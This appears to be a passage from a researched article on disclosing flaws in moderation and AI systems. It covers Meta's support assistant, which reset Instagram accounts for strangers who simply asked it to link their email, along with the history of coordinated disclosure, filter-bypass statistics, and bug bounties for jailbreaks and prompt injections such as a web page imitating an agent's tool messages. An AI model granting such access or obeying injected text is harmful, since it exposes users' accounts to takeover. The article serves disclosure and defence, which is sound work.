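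In August, after Wired found similar ads, Meta said that most of them had reached few people. Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM* reports that Meta also said many of them predated a new AI system for blocking forbidden ads at upload. The average reach in the September findings fits the first claim. The ads still running after the September clean-up raise doubts about how much the new system catches, although some may have been uploaded before it started.

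The Tech Transparency Project also found that Meta changed its public records of more than a hundred ads it had already removed, relabeling them from adult content violations to child exploitation. Meta had correctly removed the ads but recorded the wrong reason, which suggests that its statistics may undercount this kind of abuse.

Outside groups can also check moderation by reporting ads and counting how many the platforms remove. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the European consumer organisation BEUC and its members reported to Meta, TikTok and Google nearly 900 ads they suspected of breaking EU law. The companies took down 27%, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. Some of the rest may have been lawful, but 27% is still low for ads that a consumer organisation had already flagged.

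Google replied that it blocks over 99% of violating ads before they run. Meta said it removed over 159 million scam ads in a year, 92% before anyone reported them. Neither percentage can include bad ads that nobody has found. Suppose a company blocks 990 scam ads, finds 10 more after they run, and never notices another 1,000. It can truthfully report that it blocked 99% of the scam ads it found, although it blocked fewer than half of those it received.

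Large-scale tests of live ads create a different problem, because software that opens thousands of apps generates false views and clicks that advertisers pay for. *From UI to Code* (2026) avoided this by getting permission from Meta, which had chosen the research team for an abuse track in its bug bounty programme. The team's tool analyses an app's code and runs a copy of the app. It examined 2,047 Android apps that contained Meta's advertising software and flagged 383 breaches of advertising rules, of which 97 concerned ad placement, 86 user interaction with ads and 200 ad content.

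The researchers manually checked ten flagged cases for each kind of rule, and all were real breaches. They reported the placement and interaction problems to Google's app store and the content problems to Meta, which was still reviewing the report when the paper appeared. With permission, they could study what happens after approval without committing ad fraud or waiting for the public to complain.

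### Meta's support assistant

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) introduced an AI support assistant for account requests as a test on Facebook in December 2025, and acknowledged that the company's support had not always met expectations. Locked-out users had long complained that they could not reach anyone. When Meta launched the assistant more widely on 19 March 2026, it promised help "from start to finish". According to Meta (2026), the assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings, and usually replied in under five seconds. Meta initially offered it to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram only in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

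Someone who forgets a password can normally request a reset link, which goes to the email address on the account. This works as proof of ownership because a stranger can't read the owner's mail. The attackers found a way to have the link sent to them. They disguised their internet connection so that it appeared to come from the owner's area, began a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant, and asked it to connect the account to their own email address.

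The system sent a one-time code to the new email address, then sent a reset link once the attacker had entered the code. Koebler (2026) described a video of the whole exchange in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, an article for the news site 404 Media. This apparent security check proved only that the person in the chat could read mail at the new address, not that they owned the Instagram account.

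The false location may have helped because Meta treats location as a sign of identity. In December, the company said its recovery systems were better than ever at recognising familiar locations. In March, it gave an example of an account takeover that its AI had detected and prevented, in which a login from a new place was followed by changes to the password and profile. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* suggested that the assistant relied on location when deciding whether to help, but Meta has not confirmed this.

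The start of the attacks is less clear than their end. Koebler reported that a Telegram account that tracked them had posted about the flaw at the end of March and later wrote that the method had been "quietly working for months". Meta's breach notice to the state of Maine gives 17 April as the start. People who trade in stolen accounts have reason to exaggerate, and a Telegram post doesn't prove that the method already worked. But Meta's date may be only that of the earliest misuse it could identify, and its notices don't explain how it chose the date.

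The public learned of the flaw on the weekend of 30 and 31 May, when instructions spread across Telegram and hijackers put pro-Iranian images on well-known accounts. Krebs on Security reported that the group behind one video boasted of seizing short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. The best-known example, the Obama White House account, may not have involved this flaw. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

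On Monday 1 June, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority found many similar complaints below posts by Jane Manchun Wong, who researches app features and had lost her own account. It also reported one Telegram channel's claim that Meta had only removed the option to get support.

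Meta's documents partly support that last claim. Meta had switched the tool off on 31 May and cancelled every reset link the tool had produced, but its letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general still listed the email check as something to repair. The documents did not describe the bug as fixed until the *Notice of security incident* (2026), which Meta addressed to affected users on 12 June. So on 1 June "fixed" apparently meant that Meta had switched the tool off.

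Switching it off should still have stopped new attacks, so the reports from Tuesday need another explanation. Some owners probably noticed only then that they had lost an account over the weekend. Stone also said that people might receive password reset notices because Meta was securing their accounts, and a worried user could mistake such a notice for an attack. No evidence published since then shows a takeover by this method after 31 May, although only Meta employees could check thoroughly.

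The 20,225 people in the Maine Attorney General's listing are presumably an upper bound, though some news reports treated the figure as a minimum. Meta told Nebraska in a letter that its count of 37 for that state was an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. Meta counted people whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account a stranger had probably entered. Over the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May, 20,225 accounts would average about 450 a day.

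### Did the attackers defeat two-factor authentication?

Attackers did not get into protected accounts. The hackers who released the video agreed with Meta's letter on this, according to Krebs on Security, and they had no reason to understate what they could do. The protection applied at login, after the password reset, so an attacker might still have reset a protected account's password and annoyed its owner without getting in. Meta's count leaves out such accounts, so nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

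A claim about a different check may have caused confusion. Meta sometimes asks people who are recovering an account to record a short video of their face. The Decoder repeated a report by the blog The CyberSec Guru that attackers had passed this check with AI-generated videos made from victims' public photos. If so, they got past the identity check for account recovery, not the two-factor authentication that owners set up for logging in. The blog is the only source for the claim, and Meta's notices do not mention fake videos.

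### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is an old term in computer security for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. It is like a caretaker who holds the keys to every flat in a building and opens any door on request, so a burglar only has to ask. The caretaker's mistake is to check their own right to open the door instead of whether the visitor lives there.

The stranger in the Instagram case had no right to change anything on the victim's account. The support tool, however, could start a password reset for any account, because it needed that ability to help people who were locked out. It passed on the stranger's request, and because the email check was missing, the stranger was able to use the tool's authority just by asking.

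The attackers' video shows a polite, direct request with no attempt to confuse the model, which supports Meta's claim that the fault lay in ordinary code and not in the AI model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language model security, commented that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. Willison (2026) concluded that nobody should connect a support bot in a way that lets a single request take over an account.

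The evidence therefore indicates that the decisive fault was in ordinary code, but not that the design was sound. If the tool worked as intended, as Meta's letter stated, Meta intended it to pass on an address it had not checked and relied entirely on another program to refuse it.

Meta is reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. Repairing the email check closes the gap at Instagram, but some people need support because they have lost the mailbox on their account, and they will fail any strict email comparison. The system has to accept another proof of ownership from these users, and attackers can then target that proof instead. This is why the claim about fake face videos would matter if it proved true.

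The Next Web argued that a human agent would have checked the caller's identity before making such a change, but criminals sometimes trick human agents too, as Goldin's comparison with chatbots implied. The larger difference is speed, because an assistant that replies within seconds at any hour can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times a day, and each request may look unremarkable.

A researcher could look for a confused deputy by using a version of controlled submission that puts no one else's account at risk. The researcher opens two accounts, then requests a change to the first using only the details of the second. If the system approves the request, it has done so without proof that the requester owns the first account. However, the approval may have been legitimate if the system recognised the researcher's device or location.

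### Had anyone warned Meta?

Neither Meta's notices nor the press accounts of the case mention anyone reporting the flaw to the company before 31 May. Meta's letter says that the company "discovered" the vulnerability on that day, but doesn't say how. Krebs on Security reports that the instructions spread on Telegram the same day, so Meta may have learned of the flaw from the attacks themselves or from the people complaining about them.

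That silence does not prove that nobody reported the flaw, because reports to a bug bounty programme are normally confidential and a company that had overlooked one would have little reason to say so. People were discussing the flaw on Telegram about two months before Meta acted. Koebler found that by the end of May, groups for security researchers and groups for hackers were both sharing the method. Anyone in them who knew that the method worked could have reported it to Meta or sold a stolen username.

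## What are the steps of coordinated disclosure, and do they fit an AI system?

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher keeps a flaw secret for an agreed period, the embargo, while the company repairs it. The procedure suits a case like Meta's recovery tool, where engineers can add the missing email check and test it. It suits a classifier less well, because it is harder for the researcher and the company to establish and agree on whether the flaw exists and whether the company has repaired it.

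### From secrecy to a deadline

At first, a finder normally reported a flaw in private to the manufacturer or, from 1988, to the coordinator CERT/CC, and users heard nothing until a repair was ready. Many researchers came to believe that manufacturers used this secrecy to delay repairs. In the 1990s some turned to full disclosure, publishing everything at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with working attack code. This pushed manufacturers to act, but it also told attackers about the flaw before users had any protection.

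In October 2000 CERT/CC chose a middle course and said it would publish new vulnerabilities within 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives the reasoning, which is that people who find a flaw and see no prospect of orderly publication often feel they must publish it themselves to force the company to act.

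People called this kind of compromise "responsible disclosure". Critics objected that "responsible" implied that any researcher who published against a company's wishes was irresponsible, but not a company that ignored a report for a year. Microsoft switched to "coordinated" in 2010, and many others followed. Some firms, such as the security company Securin (2026), still treat the two names as synonyms.

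The new name did not specify who sets the date. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, described coordinated disclosure as a system in which the company always sets it. Its researchers had worked that way for over a decade, but many repairs took more than six months and some never came, so the team began to set its own deadlines. Today most people would call that coordinated disclosure too, as long as the researchers tell the company first.

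### The steps and the deadlines

Two international standards cover different parts of coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the company handles those reports internally, from investigation to repair. Neither standard sets a deadline in days.

Security agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom give more practical advice in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). A researcher who finds a flaw should exploit it only as far as needed to confirm it, then report it privately through a dedicated channel, because customer support staff may overlook or leak the report. The company acknowledges the report within a stated time, such as two to three business days, then validates it and judges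 the risk. Engineers repair the flaw, look for others of the same kind, and let the researcher check the repair. Finally, the company publishes an advisory. The agencies oppose silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without mentioning it.

Project Zero changed its deadline on 13 November 2026. Previously, a company had 90 days to repair a flaw, and if it did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, said this no longer gave companies enough reason to hurry. The team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and that period will shrink in two stages, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI also report flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure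 for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets short deadlines, while OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves them open by default.

| Who reports the flaw | When it publishes | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the first report, fixed or not | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw, later if the repair means changing a standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Flaws under attack, flaws already public, rare hardware cases |
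| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others, or on release of a patch if sooner; full details usually 30 days after the patch | 14 more days if a repair is close; 7 days in total if attackers are using the flaw |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | Publishes when it sees a public interest |

For now, Google Project Zero's new rule gives companies that fix flaws quickly more time before the details are published, and slower companies less. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a company that fixed a flaw on day 47 previously had until day 77, and one that took 83 days had until day 113. Both now have until day 90.

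Most companies meet such deadlines. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero reported 1,927 flaws under its 90-day rule. Companies repaired 1,629 in time and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, and the team published the other 60 unrepaired. The grace period has since ended. If companies kept working at the same speed, the team would publish about 15% of flaws before a repair instead of 3%, though some of the 238 may have missed the deadline only because companies had the extra days.

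### A worked example

Suppose a researcher studies the image filter of an online marketplace that bans handguns, and decides to allow 90 days.

On Monday 4 January 2027 she finishes her tests. She uploaded 200 of her own photographs of handguns as draft listings that customers could not see, and the filter blocked 184. After she made the same small edit to every photograph, it blocked only 30. She repeated both runs on another day, got similar results, and then deleted the drafts.

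On 5 January she sends the marketplace a private report. It describes the edit, the counts, the dates and the account she used, and includes 100 of her photographs. It also gives 5 April as the date she intends to publish. The company acknowledges the report on 7 January, and on 21 January its engineers confirm that the edit works on their own photographs.

On 2 March the company deploys a retrained filter and asks her to check it. She applies the edit to the 100 photographs she had held back, and the filter blocks 91 of them, about the same share as it blocked without the edit. On 5 April she publishes the test design, the results and a general description of the edit. The company publishes its own notice the same day and credits her.

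### What can go wrong with a classifier

The example went smoothly because the researcher measured rates and held back half of her photographs, neither of which she would have needed to do for an ordinary software bug.

A trained classifier usually gives the same picture the same score each time, but the platform may run several versions at once or retrain overnight, and a language model can give different answers to the same input. A company engineer who tried a single edited picture would have had a 15% chance of seeing the filter block it, and might have closed the report as impossible to reproduce. With an edit that works two times in five, that chance would be 60%. Researchers can make the opposite mistake, because the marketplace's filter misses 8% of unedited handgun pictures. Someone who tries fifty useless edits, each on a different picture, should expect about four to seem to work.

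Repair is harder to judge than validation. If the company had only added the researcher's 100 photographs to its training data, the new filter might have blocked those photographs while the same edit still worked on photographs of any other handgun. Google Translate's repair after Boucher's report likewise covered only some of his techniques. Cattell and colleagues also warn that a problem solved in one version of a model may return in the next, because the developer keeps retraining it.

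Companies and researchers disagree about how hard these repairs are. Google has stated that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. Both sides may be right, since blocking a known class can be quick even if ruling out every variant is impossible. A deadline works best when the company and the researcher agree beforehand on what counts as a repair, such as a block rate on pictures the company has never seen.

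The repair also has no version number. A researcher can install an old copy of a program to prove that a bug existed, but once a company changes a filter on its own servers, nobody outside can reproduce the problem, as Cattell and colleagues point out. The researcher's dated records then become the main proof. Public catalogues treat such cases inconsistently. The CVE programme gave a number to a flaw in Proofpoint's email protection system that let outsiders use its scores to build a copy of the model. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, which also relies on machine learning, CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw received no CVE number.

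Disclosure is easier in one respect when the filter runs on the company's own servers. Users of ordinary software stay exposed until they install the update, which is why Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a repair before publishing details. A marketplace can replace its filter for everyone at once, so users don't need that delay once the flaw is actually fixed.

Other companies may need the report, however. The same edit could work on any marketplace that bought the same filter or trained one on similar pictures, just as Boucher's encoding tricks worked on several companies' systems. If the researcher publishes once one company has finished its repair, she exposes the rest. If she tells them all, she runs into a problem that CISA and its partner agencies warn about, which is that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. Project Zero doesn't share its reports with third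 parties by default because it has seen leaks and slower repairs. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI partly to pass reports of shared flaws to a coordinator.

### Two proposals for adapting the procedure

Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure in 2024. It begins with a fuller version of the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. The card would state what the whole system is meant to do, with measurable targets where possible, and which known problems the company doesn't expect to solve within a year. One sample target, for a malware detector, is a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for each large customer. A report would consist of sample inputs, the outputs the system should not have given, and an argument that those outputs violate the card.

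The company would first check that the samples support the report, then whether the card covers it. It could reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data. The researcher could appeal to an independent panel. Because only the company holds the complete data, the panel could ask for the company's own figures and examine them in confidence. If the report was accepted, the company would keep the samples and automatically rerun them on later versions of the system.

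The panel is the most useful part of the proposal, but companies have the least reason to accept it because it could overrule them. The card is easier to abuse. A company could avoid reports about a weakness by listing it as a known limitation. For a moderation system, exact targets could also help people evade it. For the automatic check, Cattell and colleagues suggest adding reported samples to both the training and testing data, but a filter trained on a set of pictures will tend to pass a test on the same pictures even if the method behind them still works. The samples need to be split between training and testing, as in the marketplace example.

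In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute applied disclosure to the safeguards of generative AI systems. They define safeguards as techniques that stop an AI system from producing output that breaks its developer's rules (quoted in Parsons, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*). These techniques include training a model to refuse and adding separate classifiers, so the advice covers something close to an automated moderation system.

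The agencies suggest principles for programmes that accept reports of safeguard bypasses, with or without payment. The developer should define the scope so that participants know what counts as success. Before inviting outsiders, it should do its own review of the system and deal with the weaknesses it finds. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools to copy and share it. An identifier would have helped the marketplace's engineers find the exact upload and the version of the filter that checked it.

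According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies cautioned that assessing and managing reports can take a lot of work, that developers need sound basic security practices beforehand, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Professional Security's summary of the advice adds that without basic processes, reported bypasses might not be handled properly. A company that collects bypasses it can't fix also creates a list that attackers would want to steal.

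The agencies see merit in a mixed programme that lets anyone take part but gives trusted testers more access. They left open how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used, and how companies should cooperate on attacks that work across several models. The question of cooperation matters most for coordinated disclosure, because the answer determines who has to be ready before publication.

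### Publishing a bypass that nobody can fully fix

Suppose that on 5 April the edit still gets a third of handgun pictures past the filter, and the company doesn't expect to reduce that share this year.

The best argument for delaying publication is that a bypass is often a complete attack. Project Zero has long argued that publishing a few unrepaired flaws barely helps attackers, because they usually have to combine each flaw with others and need skill to turn it into a working attack. But the team made an exception for design flaws and other bugs that need little further work, which some attackers wait for. A photo edit that any seller can make falls under this exception, so publishing it could multiply the number of people using it and might expose other marketplaces too. CERT/CC also doubts that announcing flaws unnecessarily serves the public when nobody has evidence of attacks.

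The case for prompt publication is that a flaw without a full repair could stay secret forever if researchers waited for one. The people with most reason to evade a filter may already know how, as the Roblox players did. Meanwhile, parents, customers and regulators go on trusting a protection that fails a third of the time, and the company feels little pressure to improve it. When a company tells Project Zero that it won't repair a flaw, the team publishes, because it reasons that a bug the company doesn't consider worth fixing needs no secrecy. Project Zero reports that deadlines have made companies faster, with one responding 40% sooner over seven years. The weak response to Boucher's private report also supports prompt publication.

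Each side's argument is strongest for a different part of the publication. Customers need to know that the filter fails, how often, and how long the company has known, but they don't need the edit. The researcher can publish the failure rate and the company's response on 5 April and hold back the method while it still works. There is a precedent for this. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing within about a week that it had reported a flaw, naming the company, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the non-disclosure agreements in AI bounty programmes to allow a similar general account.

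If researchers withhold the method, others can't check the result or build a defence, and a skilled person may still work out the method from a hint. The independent panel in Cattell and colleagues' proposal could check the full evidence in private. The trade-off is different for wrongful enforcement. If a filter bans people for posting harmless pictures, a public warning lets users avoid the ban and helps attackers little, unless they can use the same pictures to get a victim's account banned.

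### Does AI-assisted discovery end the long embargo?

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. In 2026 many software maintainers concluded that this period had become very short. On 28 April, Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, asked a security mailing list whether secrecy still had any point for flaws that researchers find with a large language model (LLM). He coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, an open-source system for running cloud services. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could find such flaws just as easily, and said his team's process, which already limited embargoes to 90 days, was "bursting at the seams".

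Bachmeyer (2026) argued in reply that if an embargo slows the repair, maintainers should refuse it and work in public, because nobody knows who else has asked the same tool the same question. Tarreau (2026), a long-standing Linux developer, had already stopped waiting to release repairs. He removes unneeded details from their descriptions before releasing them, and he believes embargoes "now play against security". Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of widely used internet address software who seemed to agree.

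The clearest evidence for their view is a Linux flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag. Its finder negotiated an embargo of only five days, and third parties broke it within hours, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Google's *Expanding Transparency* adds that the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This is weaker evidence, since the total number of reports may also have grown and not every duplicate arrives during an embargo.

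Someone posting as ROI AI objected that OpenStack had not called any of their dozen reports a duplicate, and said they would not have reported one serious flaw if they had known the project would handle it in public. Bachmeyer presumed that a machine had written the message. There is still a real risk that a project that refuses secrecy will receive fewer reports from people who want it.

The strongest argument against short deadlines is that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs, about one in eight, though many reports may have been recent and it may have missed some repairs. Two weeks later it still announced that it would cut its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious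 Bugs* reported its reasoning that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Companies consulted by Project Zero feared that a harsh deadline would make them repair the bugs it reported ahead of worse ones, which is partly why the team will not reach 30 days until 2028.

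These arguments concern program code, which an attacker can often copy and search in private for as long as they like. A marketplace's filter runs on its own servers, so an attacker has to test it with uploads that the company can count and may lose their account for trying. They also have no patch to download and analyse. A bypass that took thousands of automated attempts to find may therefore stay secret for some time, so a 90-day embargo can still be useful. A bypass that a frustrated user could find by chance in an afternoon has probably spread already, whether or not anyone used AI to find it.

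## Which reports do companies accept?

Coordinated disclosure relies on companies wanting reports, but they often don't want reports of flaws in their moderation and approval systems. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all widened the scope of their bug bounty programmes beyond ordinary security bugs, but in different ways, so one company may pay for a report on how to bypass a comment filter while another would reject it.

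### How bounties grew beyond security bugs

Google has paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities since 2010. From about 2016, it also paid people who found ways past its abuse, fraud and spam systems, and on 15 August 2018 it formally invited such reports. Brown and Henson (2018), in *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse*, gave examples such as bypassing account recovery at scale or buying things from Google without paying. They wrote that valid reports tend to lead to a change in the product's code, while a single spam email or forbidden post only leads to someone removing it. The flaw in Instagram's recovery tool eight years later closely matched their account recovery example.

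Twitter went further in 2021 by paying for evidence of unfairness, which can occur without an attacker. Users had complained in October 2020 that the software that cropped photos for previews did not treat all groups of people equally. Twitter's study confirmed this, and in May 2021 the company began showing standard photos uncropped, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. It then gave outsiders the code and invited them to look for harms. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August, and four judges scored entries using a published rubric (Twitter, 2021). The winners shared $7,000 (Tech Brew, 2021).

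AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but pointed out that five winners received an average of $1,400 each, and that the image-cropping algorithm was relatively unimportant. Anyone could already have tested it by posting pictures from a dummy account. Twitter also risked little, since it had started to abandon the cropping before the contest began. Still, publishing the code let entrants run as many tests as they liked on their own machines.

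Meta's extensions were more closely related to fraud. On 15 December 2021, Meta (2021) added scraping, the automated collection of users' data, to its bug bounty program. It rewarded reports of scraped data sets with donations to a charity of the researcher's choice, so that nobody could profit by scraping data and then reporting it.

Between then and April 2023, Meta also began paying for ways round its "integrity safeguards", the checks meant to limit abuse. Meta (2023) traced the idea to fraud investigators who had worked with the product security team. SecurityWeek's *Meta Offers Rewards for Flaws Allowing Attackers to Bypass Integrity Checks* listed the sums:

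| Flaw | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Creating advertising credit without a valid payment method | $20,000 |
| Earning advertising revenue from fake views, without bots or fake accounts | $20,000 |
| Erasing an unpaid balance without a valid payment | $15,000 |
| Taking credit for an app installation that an ad did not cause | $10,000 |
| Performing a sensitive business action without the two-factor prompt | $2,000 |

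Meta also invited reports of ways to escape an account suspension, tamper with an appeal, get around app review, or change an app's identity after it had passed. It accepted reports of ways to interfere with restrictions on someone else's business, which comes close to the deliberate triggering described earlier. However, the announced payouts were mostly for flaws that cost Meta or its advertisers money.

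### Google's current rules

Google runs a separate bounty for abuse risks, its term for working features with weak protections. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* use Google Maps to explain the difference between a technique and an instance. Reporting a way to change a business's rating with fake reviews that Google's systems fail to detect qualifies, but reporting that one business probably has fake ratings does not.

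Under Google's rules before October 2025, rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337. Google set the amount by rating a flaw's impact and its probability as high, medium or low. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, as well as the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. A flaw rated medium on both earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned only public credit.

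The same rules contained a table for AI products, which Google (2023) first published in October 2023. Google excluded wrong classifications with no plausible route to harm, but accepted cases in which an attacker could "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" for gain. Of all the companies' rules, this was the most useful to a researcher who had found a way past a moderation filter, although Google did not say whether a filter for hateful comments counts as a security control.

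In October 2025 Google moved AI products into a separate bug bounty programme, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters, among others. The article lists jailbreaks and prompt injections as excluded, but the second exclusion presumably applies only to instructions that users type into their own sessions, since an injection that changed a victim's account would be an accepted attack.

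SecurityWeek's list of accepted attacks has no entry for misclassification, so the old sentence may no longer apply. A researcher who bypasses a filter on, say, YouTube comments can instead report it to Google's Abuse programme, which Google has kept. The programme's general test is whether a technique could cause significant harm through a Google service, and it applies to filters with or without AI.

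The base reward in the AI programme reaches $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Few reports earn that much. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counted just over 140 reports on generative AI products in the first year, about one in six of which led to a fix, and a little over $50,000 in payments. Total payments had passed $430,000 by October 2025. But Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* mentions an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 that paid more than $400,000 for some 70 reports on AI. If the total includes that event, researchers who used the public form earned only a small part of it.

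### Meta's current rules

Meta's bounty program covers security and privacy flaws. It excludes spam and social engineering (tricking people), risks that Meta says it knows about and tries to prevent by other means. For its language models, Meta wants reports of serious privacy or security problems, such as a way to extract training data. It pays at least $500 for any report that earns a bounty.

Meta's *Payout guidelines* set a maximum payout for each kind of flaw, including $130,000 for taking over an account, $20,000 for bypassing two-factor authentication and $10,000 for bypassing restrictions on advertising credits. They list no payout for escaping a suspension or tampering with an appeal, and the scope page mentions neither. Meta may still accept such reports as security bugs, but a researcher would have to argue that they qualify.

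The flaw in Instagram's recovery tool would have fit the account takeover category. The maximum bounty of $130,000 is large for a bug bounty, but less than the half a million dollars the hijackers boasted they could get for reselling short usernames. Someone triaging the report might also have read "I asked the chatbot to connect the account to my email address" as social engineering and closed it as out of scope.

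Meta pays much more when a fault in its AI exposes other people. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that the bounty for Muse, an agent that browses the web and handles email for its user, has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions. One researcher earned $90,000 for a prompt injection in which a web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and caused the agent to do things its safeguards should have stopped. Another $90,000 went to a researcher who used specially formatted text to defeat a filter that hides one-time passcodes in emails.

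That second finding is a filter bypass, and it resembles the altered text that Boucher and colleagues used against toxicity classifiers. It is more valuable because a passcode can give an attacker access to someone's account, which a toxic comment cannot. Meta's classifiers now detect the original browsing attack and 100 variations of it, which gives some idea of what Meta accepts as a fix. Meta has not published a false-positive rate, so the classifiers may also be blocking harmless pages.

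### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI opened a public safety bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that could cause real harm but are not security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) invited reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans, bypass the controls that detect automated use, or manipulate the signals it uses to decide whether to trust an account, all of which are flaws in automated moderation. The programme also covers third-party prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent, if they work at least 50% of the time.

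OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or give information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may make exceptions for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

The top reward is $7,500, and the researcher must recommend clear steps or mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that OpenAI won't pay for "general product improvements". This could exclude many classifier flaws, because an outside researcher may have nothing more specific to recommend than training on more examples.

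OpenAI's security bounty pays far more. The company raised its top reward to $172,000, including bonuses, in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

OpenAI also pays for one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that defeats the model's safeguards across a set of test questions, in this case about biological risks. In July 2026, it turned an earlier contest into a permanent private programme for these jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The reward rose from $25,000 to $50,000, with smaller awards possible for partial success. The full reward is more than OpenAI pays for anything in its public safety bounty.

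| Programme | Accepts | Excludes | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, abuse | Techniques that could cause significant harm | Single instances of abuse | $13,337 before October 2025 |
| Google, AI products | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | Jailbreaks and other content problems | $30,000 with bonuses |
| Meta, main bounty | Security and privacy flaws, including some in language models | Spam and social engineering | $300,000 |
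| OpenAI, safety | Evading bans, beating anti-automation controls, hijacking agents | General jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks, by invitation | Other jailbreaks | $50,000 |

No entry in the table covers wrongful enforcement that involves no attacker. A filter that bans people for posting pictures of chessboards harms them, but Google asks for an attack scenario under its abuse rules and sends people with account problems to its help pages. The users who exposed Discord's mistaken bans would have had little to submit to any of these programmes unless they could show that someone might use the pictures to get a victim banned.

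### One filter bypass in three programmes

Suppose a researcher finds a way of rewording threats that gets some of them past a platform's comment filter. The filter blocked all fifty of her threats in their original wording. When she reworded each one and posted it on a page only she could see, four (8%) got through.

If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, the chance that all fifty fail is 0.92^50, or about 1.5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 98.5%. Nine attempts give a better than even chance. A person who wants to threaten somebody needs only one comment to get through, and a program can produce fifty rewordings in seconds. Suspending accounts after five blocked threats would stop most attackers before they succeeded.

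**Google** would probably consider the report because it describes a technique, and the company has invited reports of ways past its abuse systems since 2018. The researcher would have to show significant harm, for example by explaining how someone could use the method to threaten many people. An 8% success rate might not count as "reliably" triggering a misclassification under the older AI table, but the Abuse programme's general rule doesn't require reliability. If the panel rated both impact and probability as medium, she would receive $1,337 under the old scale.

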